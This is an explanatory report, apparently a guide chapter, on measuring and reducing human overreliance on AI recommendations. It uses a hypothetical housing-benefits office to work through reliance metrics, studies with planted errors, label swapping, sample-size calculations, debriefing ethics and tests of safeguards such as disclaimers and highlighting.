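The AI alone would decide 90 percent of claims correctly. In a month of 10,000 claims, the caseworkers would make 9,030 correct decisions by checking the AI's recommendations, only 30 more than if they accepted every one.

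The AI made three right recommendations for every wrong one in the test, compared with nine in live work, so the test gave caseworkers more chances to correct the AI and fewer chances to reject good advice than the same number of live cases would.

The same arithmetic gives the AI accuracy above which checking reduces the number of right decisions. If caseworkers reject a share *c* of wrong recommendations and a share *r* of right ones, that threshold is *c* ÷ (*c* + *r*), which here is 0.48 ÷ 0.53, or 90.6 percent. If a software update raised the AI's accuracy to 95 percent and caseworkers kept rejecting recommendations at the same rates, 92.7 percent of decisions would be right. That is 235 fewer right decisions a month than if they accepted every recommendation.

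Even the 30 extra decisions are doubtful. With 400 test claims, the margin of error around 90.3 percent is more than two percentage points either way, so the office can't tell whether checking helps or hurts. The calculation also assumes that caseworkers would stay as alert when errors are rarer, and Microsoft's warning about rare mistakes gives some reason to doubt that.

Some measures need this correction more than others. RAIR, RSR, overreliance and underreliance are each calculated from one kind of case, so a different mix of cases doesn't change them if people behave the same way. The switch fraction would rise from 55 to 64 percent, because the AI is right in a larger share of the disagreements in live work. Someone who compared the test with live records could mistake that rise for growing dependence on the AI.

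### Telling better judgement from greater suspicion

Suppose a safeguard raises the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers reject from 48 to 60 percent. They may have become better at spotting errors, or they may just be rejecting more recommendations overall. *Signal detection theory* separates these possibilities by treating each rejection as an attempt to detect an error. Rejecting a wrong recommendation is a *hit*, and rejecting a right one is a *false alarm*. Before the safeguard, the caseworkers have a hit rate of 48 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

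The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the caseworker some impression of wrongness, and that she rejects it when the impression passes her threshold. Wrong recommendations tend to make a stronger impression than right ones, but the two overlap. *Sensitivity* (*d′*) is the distance between the two averages, and the *criterion* (*c*, a different quantity from the share *c* above) shows where she sets her threshold:

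*d′* = *Z*(hit rate) − *Z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(hit rate) + *Z*(false-alarm rate)]

*Z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. For 48 percent it is −0.05, just below the middle, and for 5 percent it is −1.64. Sensitivity is therefore −0.05 + 1.64, or about 1.6, where zero would mean guessing. The criterion is about 0.85, where zero would be neutral. A positive criterion means that caseworkers are biased towards accepting recommendations and want strong evidence before they reject one.

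That bias is not necessarily a fault, because when nine recommendations in ten are right, it makes sense to need a good reason to reject one. If caseworkers kept the same sensitivity but moved to a neutral threshold, they would reject 79 percent of wrong recommendations and 21 percent of right ones. In live work they would make about 7,870 right decisions a month, fewer than the 9,000 they would make by accepting every recommendation.

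Caseworkers would get the most claims right with a threshold of about 1.4, which is higher than their current one. They would then decide about 9,150 claims correctly but catch only 28 percent of the AI's errors. An office that promises to catch the AI's mistakes and also wants as many right decisions as possible may find that these aims conflict. A lower threshold might still be justified if missing a wrongful refusal is much worse than a mistake caused by rejecting good advice.

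Caseworkers would need a sensitivity of about 2.0 to meet the 60 and 4 percent limits in the office's pass criterion. At their present 1.6, they could reach 60 percent only by lowering their threshold until they rejected about 9 percent of right recommendations, and they would then do worse than the AI alone. A warning that only made them more suspicious would therefore fail the test. To pass, caseworkers would need help seeing which recommendations are wrong.

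These figures depend on the assumption that the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width. Pooling the caseworkers also hides differences between them, since a cautious recruit and a confident veteran may have very different thresholds.

An interface's design can shift people's decision thresholds without obviously affecting their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Of these, one got only the recommendations, one also got an explanation, and one also got a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation.

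In this experiment, a hit meant spotting a theme that was there, not catching an AI error. The threshold was how much evidence people needed before they said a theme was there. All three groups given recommendations had lower thresholds than people working alone, by 0.19 to 0.34. The threshold of the group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from that of people working alone. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

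If a new tool similarly lowered benefit-fraud investigators' threshold for accusing someone, they would accuse more innocent claimants and miss fewer guilty ones, but their accuracy might look the same as before. Benk and Miller also found that knowing more about the task improved sensitivity but had no effect on the threshold. They conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but this goes further than their evidence. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, with ten practice questions and ten test questions each.

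### How well could the caseworkers have done?

When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, researchers who look at individual decisions often find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance by the usual definition. Yet the overall result makes people seem to have relied on the AI too little. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this contradiction arises because the usual definition does not separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases.

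One definition of the *reliance level* is how often a person goes with the AI when it disagrees with her first judgement. On a yes-or-no task, this is the switch fraction. Researchers can then compare real people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the first judgement and the advice, and chooses whichever answer is more likely to be right.

In a month of live claims, the caseworkers and the AI would initially disagree on 2,600. The AI would be right on 1,800 of these and the caseworkers on 800. An ideal decision-maker who could always tell which was right would follow the AI on 1,800, or 69 percent of the disagreements. The caseworkers would follow it on 1,670, or 64 percent. They slightly underrely on the AI by Guo and colleagues' definition, even though they accept 52 percent of its wrong recommendations.

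To find out what each problem costs, Guo and colleagues calculate four scores. For the housing office, they would be:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of always following the AI and always following the first judgement. Always following the AI gives 9,000 right decisions.
- The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision-maker's score. She is wrong only when the caseworker and the AI both are, which happens on 200 claims, so she gets 9,800 right.
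- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is what she would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the caseworkers do. She would have to turn down 130 recommendations that she knew were right, which leaves 9,670.
- The caseworkers' actual score is 9,030.

Anyone working with the AI could therefore add at most 800 right decisions to its performance. Caseworkers add 30. They lose 130 because they follow the AI slightly too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. They lose the other 640 because they follow the AI in the wrong cases, which is *discrimination loss*. Telling caseworkers to trust the AI more, or less, would recover few of the 640.

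The benchmark of 9,800 is generous because reaching it would require always being able to tell who was right. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people can learn to recognise an AI's errors only if the errors follow a pattern. Guo and colleagues treat a benchmark of this kind as an upper limit. They also calculate a lower one by grouping similar cases and letting the ideal decision-maker choose the better adviser for each group. For instance, a housing office might group claims by type of tenancy.

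Guo and colleagues reanalysed three well-known experiments. In one, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers brought no clear improvement, and the original researchers suspected that the explanations had caused overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their performance much more. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was much better than the participants. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from consulting the participants, so the experiment could hardly have shown complementarity with any interface.

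In the last reanalysis, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and some had to make their own prediction before seeing the AI's. These participants had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's prediction straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking for a first judgement, as the two-step record does, can therefore change the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. If the housing office's caseworkers normally see the recommendation as soon as they open a claim, they may use it differently in a two-step test.

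Guo and colleagues' discrimination loss includes failures to reject wrong advice, but their reliance level does not. Campagner and colleagues' objection that the definition of appropriate reliance leaves out the rejection of wrong advice is therefore true only of the reliance level. A more serious limitation is that the framework covers only choices between two answers, so it doesn't apply to a caseworker who settles on an income halfway between her estimate and the AI's. Discrimination loss also has two possible causes, since people may misjudge the AI's chance of being right or their own.

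### When the advice is free text

All these measures assume that a person receives a recommendation, accepts or rejects it, and can be shown to be right or wrong. Conversations with a language model often don't fit this pattern. Suppose the housing office replaces its yes-or-no tool with a chatbot. A caseworker asks it about a tenancy agreement, rephrases her question twice, requests a draft of the decision letter and edits the result. The chatbot's early answers affect how she sees the claim, so she never makes an independent first judgement.

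Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the *unit of reliance* is also unclear. People may rely on a single word, a sentence or the general direction of an answer, and may accept one part while rejecting another. A user might find a model's argument convincing but not follow its recommendation, or follow the recommendation for her own reasons. Neither case fits sensibly into an agreement fraction.

One experiment, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), measured some of these parts separately. People who said they were more willing to rely on an AI followed its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used its explanations somewhat more (0.26). People who used the underlying evidence tended to say they were less willing to rely on the AI. Counting how much of the AI's material someone used would have combined these behaviours, even though people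 may well open the evidence to check the advice.

For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how far the final text differs from the model's draft, for instance by edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other. This shows how much of the draft the user kept, but not whether they kept the right parts. For example, the chatbot's draft letter might summarise a payslip correctly but state the wrong savings limit. A caseworker who rewrites half the letter in a kinder tone but misses the error would look much more independent by edit distance than one who corrects only the limit.

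Ibrahim and colleagues also propose recording whether people accept each component of an output, which would deal with this case. The office could deliberately put a wrong savings limit into some drafts and count how many of the final letters still contain it, which would give an overreliance rate for that one statement. They also suggest tracking whether users verify what they read, for example by clicking on sources. Someone who rarely checks may be overrelying even if the model's answers have been right so far.

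Many people ask chatbots about careers or relationships, where an evaluator can't plant a known error such as a wrong savings limit. For these questions, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome, days or weeks later if necessary. A person overrelies if she relies on the model and doesn't achieve what she wanted. She underrelies if she fails without relying on it and could have succeeded only by doing so. These definitions don't require an answer key, but outcomes also depend on luck. Someone who follows sound career advice and still doesn't get the job would count as having overrelied, while someone who gets the job despite following terrible advice would not. To separate the quality of the advice from luck, an evaluator would have to compare the outcomes of many people who had the model's help with those of similar people who did not.

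## Designing a user study with planted errors

The housing office could calculate its caseworkers' overreliance because it knew which 100 of its 400 test claims came with wrong advice. Evaluators rarely know this in live work, so they use *planted errors*, which are wrong recommendations they insert on purpose to see whether participants catch them.

Without planted errors, a study of an accurate AI system collects little data on how people respond to its mistakes. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 assisted observations (2.3 percent), so the trial provides plenty of data on whether the model helps but not much on what pathologists do when it misleads them.

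The evaluator also has to score the wrong-advice cases separately. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute had 416 people check an AI's answers, some alone and some with an AI assistant. People scored 62.5 percent alone and either 61.7 or 64.5 percent with help, depending on the assistant. Where the AI was wrong, people working alone caught 36.7 percent of the errors, but people with an assistant caught only 20.6 percent. The overall scores hid this drop because the assistants helped on the other cases.

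### A trial with doctors in Lahore

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. One patient was a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse as the day went on. Her blood test pointed to myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that weakens the muscles. The AI's recommendation was ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and it cited a muscle test that the physicians had never seen. The researchers had planted this error, which Bihorac (2026) describes in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*

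*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment with physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had received scored the participants' diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

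That average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's advice was right. If the planted errors did no harm on the other three cases, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies a gap of about 23 points on the cases with errors. Some physicians also never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. Letting physicians choose made the trial more like ordinary practice but diluted the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

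### Choosing comparison groups

The Lahore trial compared good advice with partly bad advice. It shows that the errors did harm, but not whether physicians given the flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI. Some might have missed myasthenia gravis anyway. Bihorac points out that the trial also can't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

To test the written reason, the housing office needs three groups of caseworkers deciding the same claims: one without AI, one with the AI as it works now, and one with the AI and the written reason. Comparing the first two groups on the planted-error claims shows how many mistakes the advice causes, and comparing the second and third shows what the written reason changes.

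An evaluator who only wants to test the safeguard can leave out the group without AI. A later trial from the Lahore team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, did this with 72 physicians. Both groups received AI recommendations with errors in three of six cases, but only one group also received cues about how reliable the AI was. This design can show that a safeguard helps, but not whether it helps enough to undo the harm from the erroneous recommendations.

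The same people can also serve in more than one group. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 American clinicians on cases of acute respiratory failure. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, each clinician judged two cases unaided, which gave a baseline of 73 percent, before judging others with or without AI. Bihorac reports that systematically biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from that baseline. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the noise from differences in skill, but it works badly if the first condition changes how people behave in the second. For example, a caseworker who spends the morning writing reasons might keep thinking of reasons in the afternoon. Half of the participants should therefore take the conditions in the opposite order.

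The groups also need the information they would have at work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they had contextual information that the AI lacked. On average, the context improved the radiologists' performance but the predictions did not, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Without the context, the test would have missed what these experts contributed. If it had used only wrong predictions, it would have missed their underreliance and might even have made them look good.

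### Real users or crowd workers

Crowd workers, people paid to do short tasks online, are cheap and plentiful. They are suitable participants when the real users are members of the public, such as people checking their symptoms at home. They are a poor substitute for caseworkers, who know what a suspicious tenancy agreement looks like and have seen the AI go wrong before. The office could use crowd workers to find confusing instructions, but it shouldn't use them to estimate how many errors its staff will catch.

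Professionals are harder to recruit, so studies usually ask very little of each one. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, recruited 1,339 working Greek teachers by inviting them through official school email lists, asking each to re-mark a single exercise and donating €0.50 to charity for each completed survey. One decision per person is enough to compare large groups, but it doesn't show how a teacher behaves after marking forty scripts.

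### Making the errors realistic

A planted error should be one the system could plausibly make and the participant could catch. The mistaken ALS diagnosis meets both conditions, because language models invent evidence and any physician who looked could have seen the drooping eyelids and the blood test.

Goulas and colleagues asked a group that included three educators to write marking mistakes that a teacher might make. They then gave the exercises to ChatGPT-4o and checked that its marking errors looked similar. The housing office can improve on this by using real errors from its own system. It can collect them from a sample of carefully checked claims and remove the claimants' details. If it has to invent some errors, they should also look like the real ones, including the AI's usual confident summary, because caseworkers would quickly spot a wrong recommendation that was badly written.

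Researchers can also choose cases on which a working model fails, instead of planting errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, trained a model on one set of breast cancer images and then used it on images from three collections. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The errors were realistic because a working model produced them, but the researchers had less control because they had to accept whatever mistakes it made.

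### How many errors, and of what kind

A study with more planted errors produces more decisions in which the advice is wrong, but it is also less like ordinary work. In the office's test, a quarter of the advice was wrong, compared with a tenth in live work. In Lahore, half of the flawed group's recommendations contained errors. Participants who see that many errors may become suspicious, and the study will then underestimate how many they normally miss.

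Participants may also fail to notice that an AI has become less reliable. Schlicker and colleagues had 48 physicians classify recorded heart sounds with an AI whose reliability fell in steps from 90 percent to zero. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' accuracy dropped from about 81 to 58 percent. Only 12.5 percent of the physicians volunteered that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent said so when asked directly. More than a third of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so completely. Still, an evaluator can't assume that a high error rate will make people wary, so it is worth asking participants afterwards what they noticed.

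Two systems with the same number of errors can produce very different behaviour in their users. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) had 46 people in Britain decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, a tropical disease. Each person used two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases, a flaw known as *class imbalance*. The researchers picked 30 right and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so the main difference was that the imbalanced model kept diagnosing dengue.

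Participants' average RAIR (switching to right advice) was 55 percent with the balanced model and 12 percent with the imbalanced one. Their RSR (resisting wrong advice) was 58 percent with the balanced model and 75 percent with the imbalanced one. Random switching would make the two rates add up to about 100 percent, but they added up to 113 percent with the balanced model and 87 percent with the imbalanced one. The imbalance therefore did more than make participants cautious, and seems to have stopped them telling good advice from bad.

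Von Felten and colleagues think that participants noticed the pattern and stopped relying on the model, even when it was right. The dengue diagnoses may also have looked absurd because the instructions described dengue as very rare in Europe. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but under either one, planted errors should have the same pattern as the system's real errors. If the housing office's AI sometimes misreads wages and sometimes overlooks documents, a test with only misread payslips will teach caseworkers to check payslips. The test also needs both wrong awards and wrong refusals, in random order, because people may accept mistakes in one direction more readily.

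### Whether to ask for a first judgement

RAIR and RSR require participants to give a judgement before they see the AI's advice. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a design that makes people think before they accept advice. Organisations sometimes introduce it as a safeguard, so a study that uses it with every participant may hide the overreliance that occurs in normal use.

The effect of showing participants the AI's answer before they judge for themselves seems to vary in direction as well as size, so an evaluator can't subtract a standard correction from the results. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. According to Bihorac, Stanford and Microsoft researchers found no clear difference among 70 physicians, whose reasoning scores averaged 85 percent when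 the AI went first and 82 percent when the physicians did. In the heart-sound experiment, when the AI had become completely unreliable, physicians who judged first scored 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw its answer first.

One solution is to have only some participants give a judgement before they see the advice, which shows whether the advice changed their minds. The others see the advice straight away, as they would at work. If both groups accept similar shares of the planted errors, asking for a first judgement probably hasn't distorted the results much. If the group that judged first accepts far fewer, the office should use the other group's figure as its estimate of normal overreliance.

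Another method is to collect the first judgement well before the assisted one. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with the AI's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 percent, the level needed for one type of DNA test. The AI made estimates more accurate on average, but in 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, or about 7 percent, an expert who had been right the first time agreed with the AI's wrong answer.

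Rosbach and colleagues call this a 7 percent automation bias rate. The figure is easy to misread because the 560 judgements include those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. Calculated the same way, the housing office's rate would be 8 percent (32 right answers abandoned out of 400 claims), even though its caseworkers accept 52 percent of wrong recommendations. Some of the 38 changes may also have had nothing to do with the advice, because people estimating by eye don't always give the same answer twice, and no group repeated the task without AI after the two-week gap.

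A first judgement given during the test may not be independent of the AI either. Von Felten and colleagues found that people using the imbalanced model diagnosed dengue increasingly often as the test went on, even before they saw its advice on a case, apparently because they had picked up the model's tendency. Unaided judgements from early in a study, or from a separate session, are therefore a safer baseline than those from the end.

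Whether the person or the chatbot answers first can affect the chatbot's advice as well as the person's judgement. In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, when the AI was given a physician's three suggested diagnoses, its answer included all three in 48 percent of the exchanges the researchers analysed. When the AI answered first, the two lists shared all three diagnoses in only 3 percent. Researchers who want an independent second opinion should record the person's first judgement where the chatbot can't read it.

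### Incentives and time pressure

People rely on advice differently when they are paid for accuracy. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked Americans about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated version of *Momo*. The researchers chose details that the AI model they used almost always got wrong. In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These participants consulted the AI on 4.9 of the six questions, compared with 5.4 for participants with nothing at stake, and answered correctly 17 percent of the time instead of 10. The gains were similar in two further experiments.

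A study that rewards accuracy may show less overreliance than occurs in an office that rewards closing files. The housing office should keep its normal targets during the test. If it wants to know whether different targets would help, it can test them as a separate condition. A high error rate in the study may also make incentives look more effective than they would be at a lower one. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* that as AI failures become rarer, motivating people to look for them becomes harder and more expensive. A bonus that works when a quarter of the advice is wrong might do little when only a tenth is wrong.

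Time pressure matters too, although there is little evidence on how. Rosbach and colleagues had the experts judge half of the images against a 10-second countdown. The experts gave up a right answer for a wrong one 19 times out of 280 both with and without the countdown. When they did so under the countdown, their estimates were off by 28 percentage points on average, compared with 19 without it. Under the countdown, they also moved closer to the AI's estimates overall. With only 19 cases in each condition, a few bad images could explain the difference in the size of the errors.

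Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown doesn't reproduce the time pressure pathologists experience, which comes from the pile of specimens still waiting. Caseworkers' time pressure also comes from the work still waiting, so giving them a normal day's 25 claims, with the telephone ringing, would imitate it better than an on-screen clock.

### Letting people say "I don't know"

A caseworker who is unsure can ask for another bank statement or refer the claim to a senior colleague. Many studies leave out these options and make participants answer yes or no. That hides one way AI advice can do harm, which is by persuading people that they know the answer when they don't.

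Marcoccia and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, all of whom could decline to answer. In the first, people without AI declined 36 percent of the film questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could consult it. The researchers repeated the experiment with pre-recorded wrong answers, in case technical failures had affected the result, and the figures were 44 and 3 percent. When the advice appeared automatically, they were 35 and 1 percent. Paying people for accuracy helped only a little, as those who saw automatic advice declined 7 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for people without AI.

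The extra answers were mostly wrong. Across the experiments that measured accuracy, unpaid participants got 27.5 percent right without AI and 9.2 percent right with it. Since people with AI gave fewer right answers while attempting more questions, some must have dropped answers they knew or could have worked out. People with AI were also much more confident. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants averaged 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

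If these participants had been forced to answer, those without AI would have guessed, and some would have guessed right by luck. The study would have recorded those guesses as judgements, and the data would not have shown the shift from doubt to misplaced certainty. In the housing office's test, the screen should therefore include an "I can't decide this yet" option, with a field for what the caseworker would do next. The office should count these answers separately from acceptances and rejections. Referring a claim stops a wrong recommendation from taking effect, but if referrals counted as rejections, a caseworker who referred every claim would appear to catch every error without having decided any claims.

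Small design details can affect how often people decline to answer. In the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, people without AI declined only 17 percent of the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that the ratings encouraged guessing, so they dropped the ratings from the next experiment, in which people without AI declined 32 percent. An evaluator who wants to measure both confidence and how often people decline might ask only some participants for ratings.

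These effects may differ in size for a system like the housing office's, because the questions were about film trivia and the AI was almost always wrong. Nobody has yet shown how much less often people admit doubt when the advice is right nine times out of ten. Such advice might deserve more trust, or it might make the occasional wrong answer even harder to doubt.

### Swapping the label

People who accept wrong advice from an AI might have accepted the same advice from anyone. *Label swapping* tests this by keeping the advice identical and changing only what participants believe about its source. If they accept more errors when the advice is labelled "AI", the label caused the increase.

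Goulas and colleagues used this method with their Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10, and the researchers attributed the mark at random to either a colleague or an AI grading system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. Some teachers saw four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

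When a mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it ended up 1.39 marks from the fair mark, while those who thought an AI had given it ended up 1.59 marks away. Adjusting for teachers' characteristics raised the difference to 0.30 marks, or 22 percent. The label made no measurable difference when the mark was too lenient. Teachers may have taken harshness as a sign of competence. Their ratings of the grader's ability largely accounted for the AI label's effect on harsh marks, but they gave those ratings after marking, so this explanation is tentative.

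The AI label had a smaller effect than the error teachers made under both labels. Accepting the harsh 5 would have left a teacher three marks below the fair mark, and teachers who believed the 5 came from a colleague were almost half that far below it. An evaluator who had tested only the AI label might have blamed the whole gap on automation bias and recommended a warning about AI, which would have left most of the gap in place. The study had no group that marked the exercise without seeing a 5, so it can't show how much of the shared error came from the suggestion and how much from disagreement about what the work deserved.

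A study can also compare the AI with a source of information other than a colleague. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish doctors a diagnostic signal about possible urinary tract infections. They presented it either as an AI prediction or as the result of a familiar dipstick test with the same accuracy. The housing office could compare its AI with whatever it would otherwise use, such as a recommendation from a junior caseworker.

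### How many people the study needs

The office's pass criterion allows an overreliance rate of no more than 40 percent, and the present rate is 52 percent. To detect a fall of that size by comparing two groups, the number of planted-error decisions needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.52 × 0.48 + 0.40 × 0.60] ÷ (0.52 − 0.40)² ≈ 267

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the fall, if it is real, at 80 percent. Only decisions on wrong advice count towards the 267, so if a quarter of the advice is wrong, each group has to decide roughly 1,070 claims.

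This formula treats every decision as independent, as if 267 different people each saw one planted error. Ten decisions from the same caseworker contain less information, because a trusting person will accept most errors and a sceptical one will reject most. To allow for this, the evaluator multiplies by the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of planted errors per person, and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With 10 errors each and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so each group needs about 747 decisions, or 75 people. The correlation is a guess until a pilot study measures it. If the correlation is 0.1, the office would need about 51 people per group, and if it is 0.3, about 99.

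The office has 20 caseworkers. Giving them more claims won't solve the problem, because at a correlation of 0.2 between decisions by the same person, even an unlimited number of decisions from one caseworker is equivalent to only five independent ones. Two groups of 10 could therefore provide the equivalent of at most 50 independent decisions per group.

The office could recruit caseworkers from other offices, or have each of its own work under both conditions. Comparing each caseworker's results across the two conditions removes the stable differences between trusting and sceptical caseworkers. If the written reason has about the same effect on everyone, and the first condition doesn't affect behaviour in the second, the office needs roughly 267 × 0.8 ÷ 20, or 11 planted errors per caseworker in each condition. With a quarter of the advice wrong, each caseworker would handle 88 claims across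 both conditions, which is about three and a half days' work. At the live error rate of one in ten, each would handle 220 claims over nearly nine days.

Even this study would leave part of the pass criterion unsettled. With about 660 right recommendations in each condition, it would measure the change in how often caseworkers reject good advice to within about two percentage points either way. In live work, two percentage points of good advice is 180 decisions a month, which is more than the net gain of 100 that the criterion requires. The study could therefore show that caseworkers catch more errors without showing that the office makes enough extra right decisions to justify the writing.

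The choice of errors also limits how far the results generalise. If every participant sees the same 11 errors, the results describe only those 11, however many people take part. Drawing each participant's errors from a larger pool makes it safer to generalise to the system's future errors.

### Deception and debriefing

Planted errors usually require some deception, because a study can't test whether participants notice false recommendations if they already know which ones are false. Von Felten and colleagues told participants that a company was testing two disease-screening tools, and concealed the flaw in one of them. They promised a bonus of up to £0.50 for accuracy, then paid it to everyone. At the end, they explained the study's real purpose and gave participants a second explicit chance to withdraw, because the study was not what participants had consented to. One person asked the researchers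 to exclude their data.

An employer has more reason to be careful than a university, because a caseworker may not feel free to refuse her manager's invitation and may reasonably fear that a poor score will appear in her appraisal. The office could have outsiders run the study, keep individual results from managers and make it easy to decline. It can also tell participants beforehand that the AI makes mistakes in the test, as it does in live work, without saying how many or where. This statement is true and conceals much less than a cover story would. The test should use copies of closed claims, so that no real family loses benefits because of a planted error. *Seeded checks*, which put cases with planted errors into live work, need further protections.

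Some designs avoid false statements. Rosbach and colleagues showed experts a real model's actual predictions. A label-swapping study can avoid false statements by choosing cases where a person and the AI gave the same answer, so that either label is true. Sele and Chugunova came close to this by using matched recommendations from a model and from people.

Debriefing also has to correct any false information participants learned. A caseworker who accepted a false savings limit in the test might apply it to a real claimant, and a physician might remember the invented muscle test. The evaluator should go through each planted error with the participant and point to the evidence that contradicted it. The evaluator should also tell participants how often the live system is wrong, because a test in which a quarter of the advice was false may lead them to reject good recommendations. If colleagues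 have yet to take the test, the evaluator can correct any dangerous misinformation immediately and save the full explanation until everyone has finished.

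## What tests of safeguards have found

To improve decisions, a safeguard has to reduce overreliance while keeping people willing to accept correct advice. Researchers have tested warnings, confidence scores, explanations, enforced thinking and training, and few of these consistently do both.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three safeguards for advice from a language model. A disclaimer under every answer reminded people to verify it. Highlighting coloured the words the model had generated with the least confidence, to show people where to look for mistakes. An "implicit answer" gave the model's reasoning but left out its conclusion, so people had to work that out themselves.

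About 400 American crowd workers answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o with one of the safeguards or none, and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

The table gives the results for those questions. RSR here also covers cases where the person and the AI chose different wrong answers. The last column applies the same percentage-point changes to the housing office, where in a month the AI is right in 1,800 of its disagreements with caseworkers and the caseworkers are right in 800.

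| Safeguard | Switched to right advice (RAIR) | Resisted wrong advice (RSR) | Change in the office's right decisions per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 44% | – |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | +186 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | −108 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | +8 |

People resisted more wrong advice with each of the safeguards. With highlighting and implicit answers, they also followed less of the right advice, although these drops could be due to chance. That trade-off looks reasonable in an experiment where half of the advice is wrong, but highlighting would cause more wrong decisions than it prevented in an office where nine recommendations in ten are right.

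Only the disclaimer measurably improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. With it, they followed right advice 1.62 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times without any safeguard. This is surprising because the same disclaimer appeared under right and wrong answers, so it couldn't show which answers were wrong. It may have prompted people to check.

The result is also fragile. Bo and colleagues compared this ratio twelve times across the two tasks, and only the disclaimer on the logic questions improved it significantly (*p* = 0.04, not corrected for the number of comparisons). The disclaimer did not measurably improve it for the jars. Each participant saw only four pieces of advice, in a session of about ten minutes. A caseworker would see the disclaimer 25 times a day, and people tend to stop noticing warnings that are usually unfounded (*alarm fatigue*).

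Highlighting may have failed because the colours were hard to interpret. A language model can give a word a low probability just because several synonyms would also fit, so a highlighted word is not necessarily part of a doubtful claim. Highlighting was also the only safeguard that significantly lowered people's ratings of how accurate and helpful the advice was and how confident it made them.

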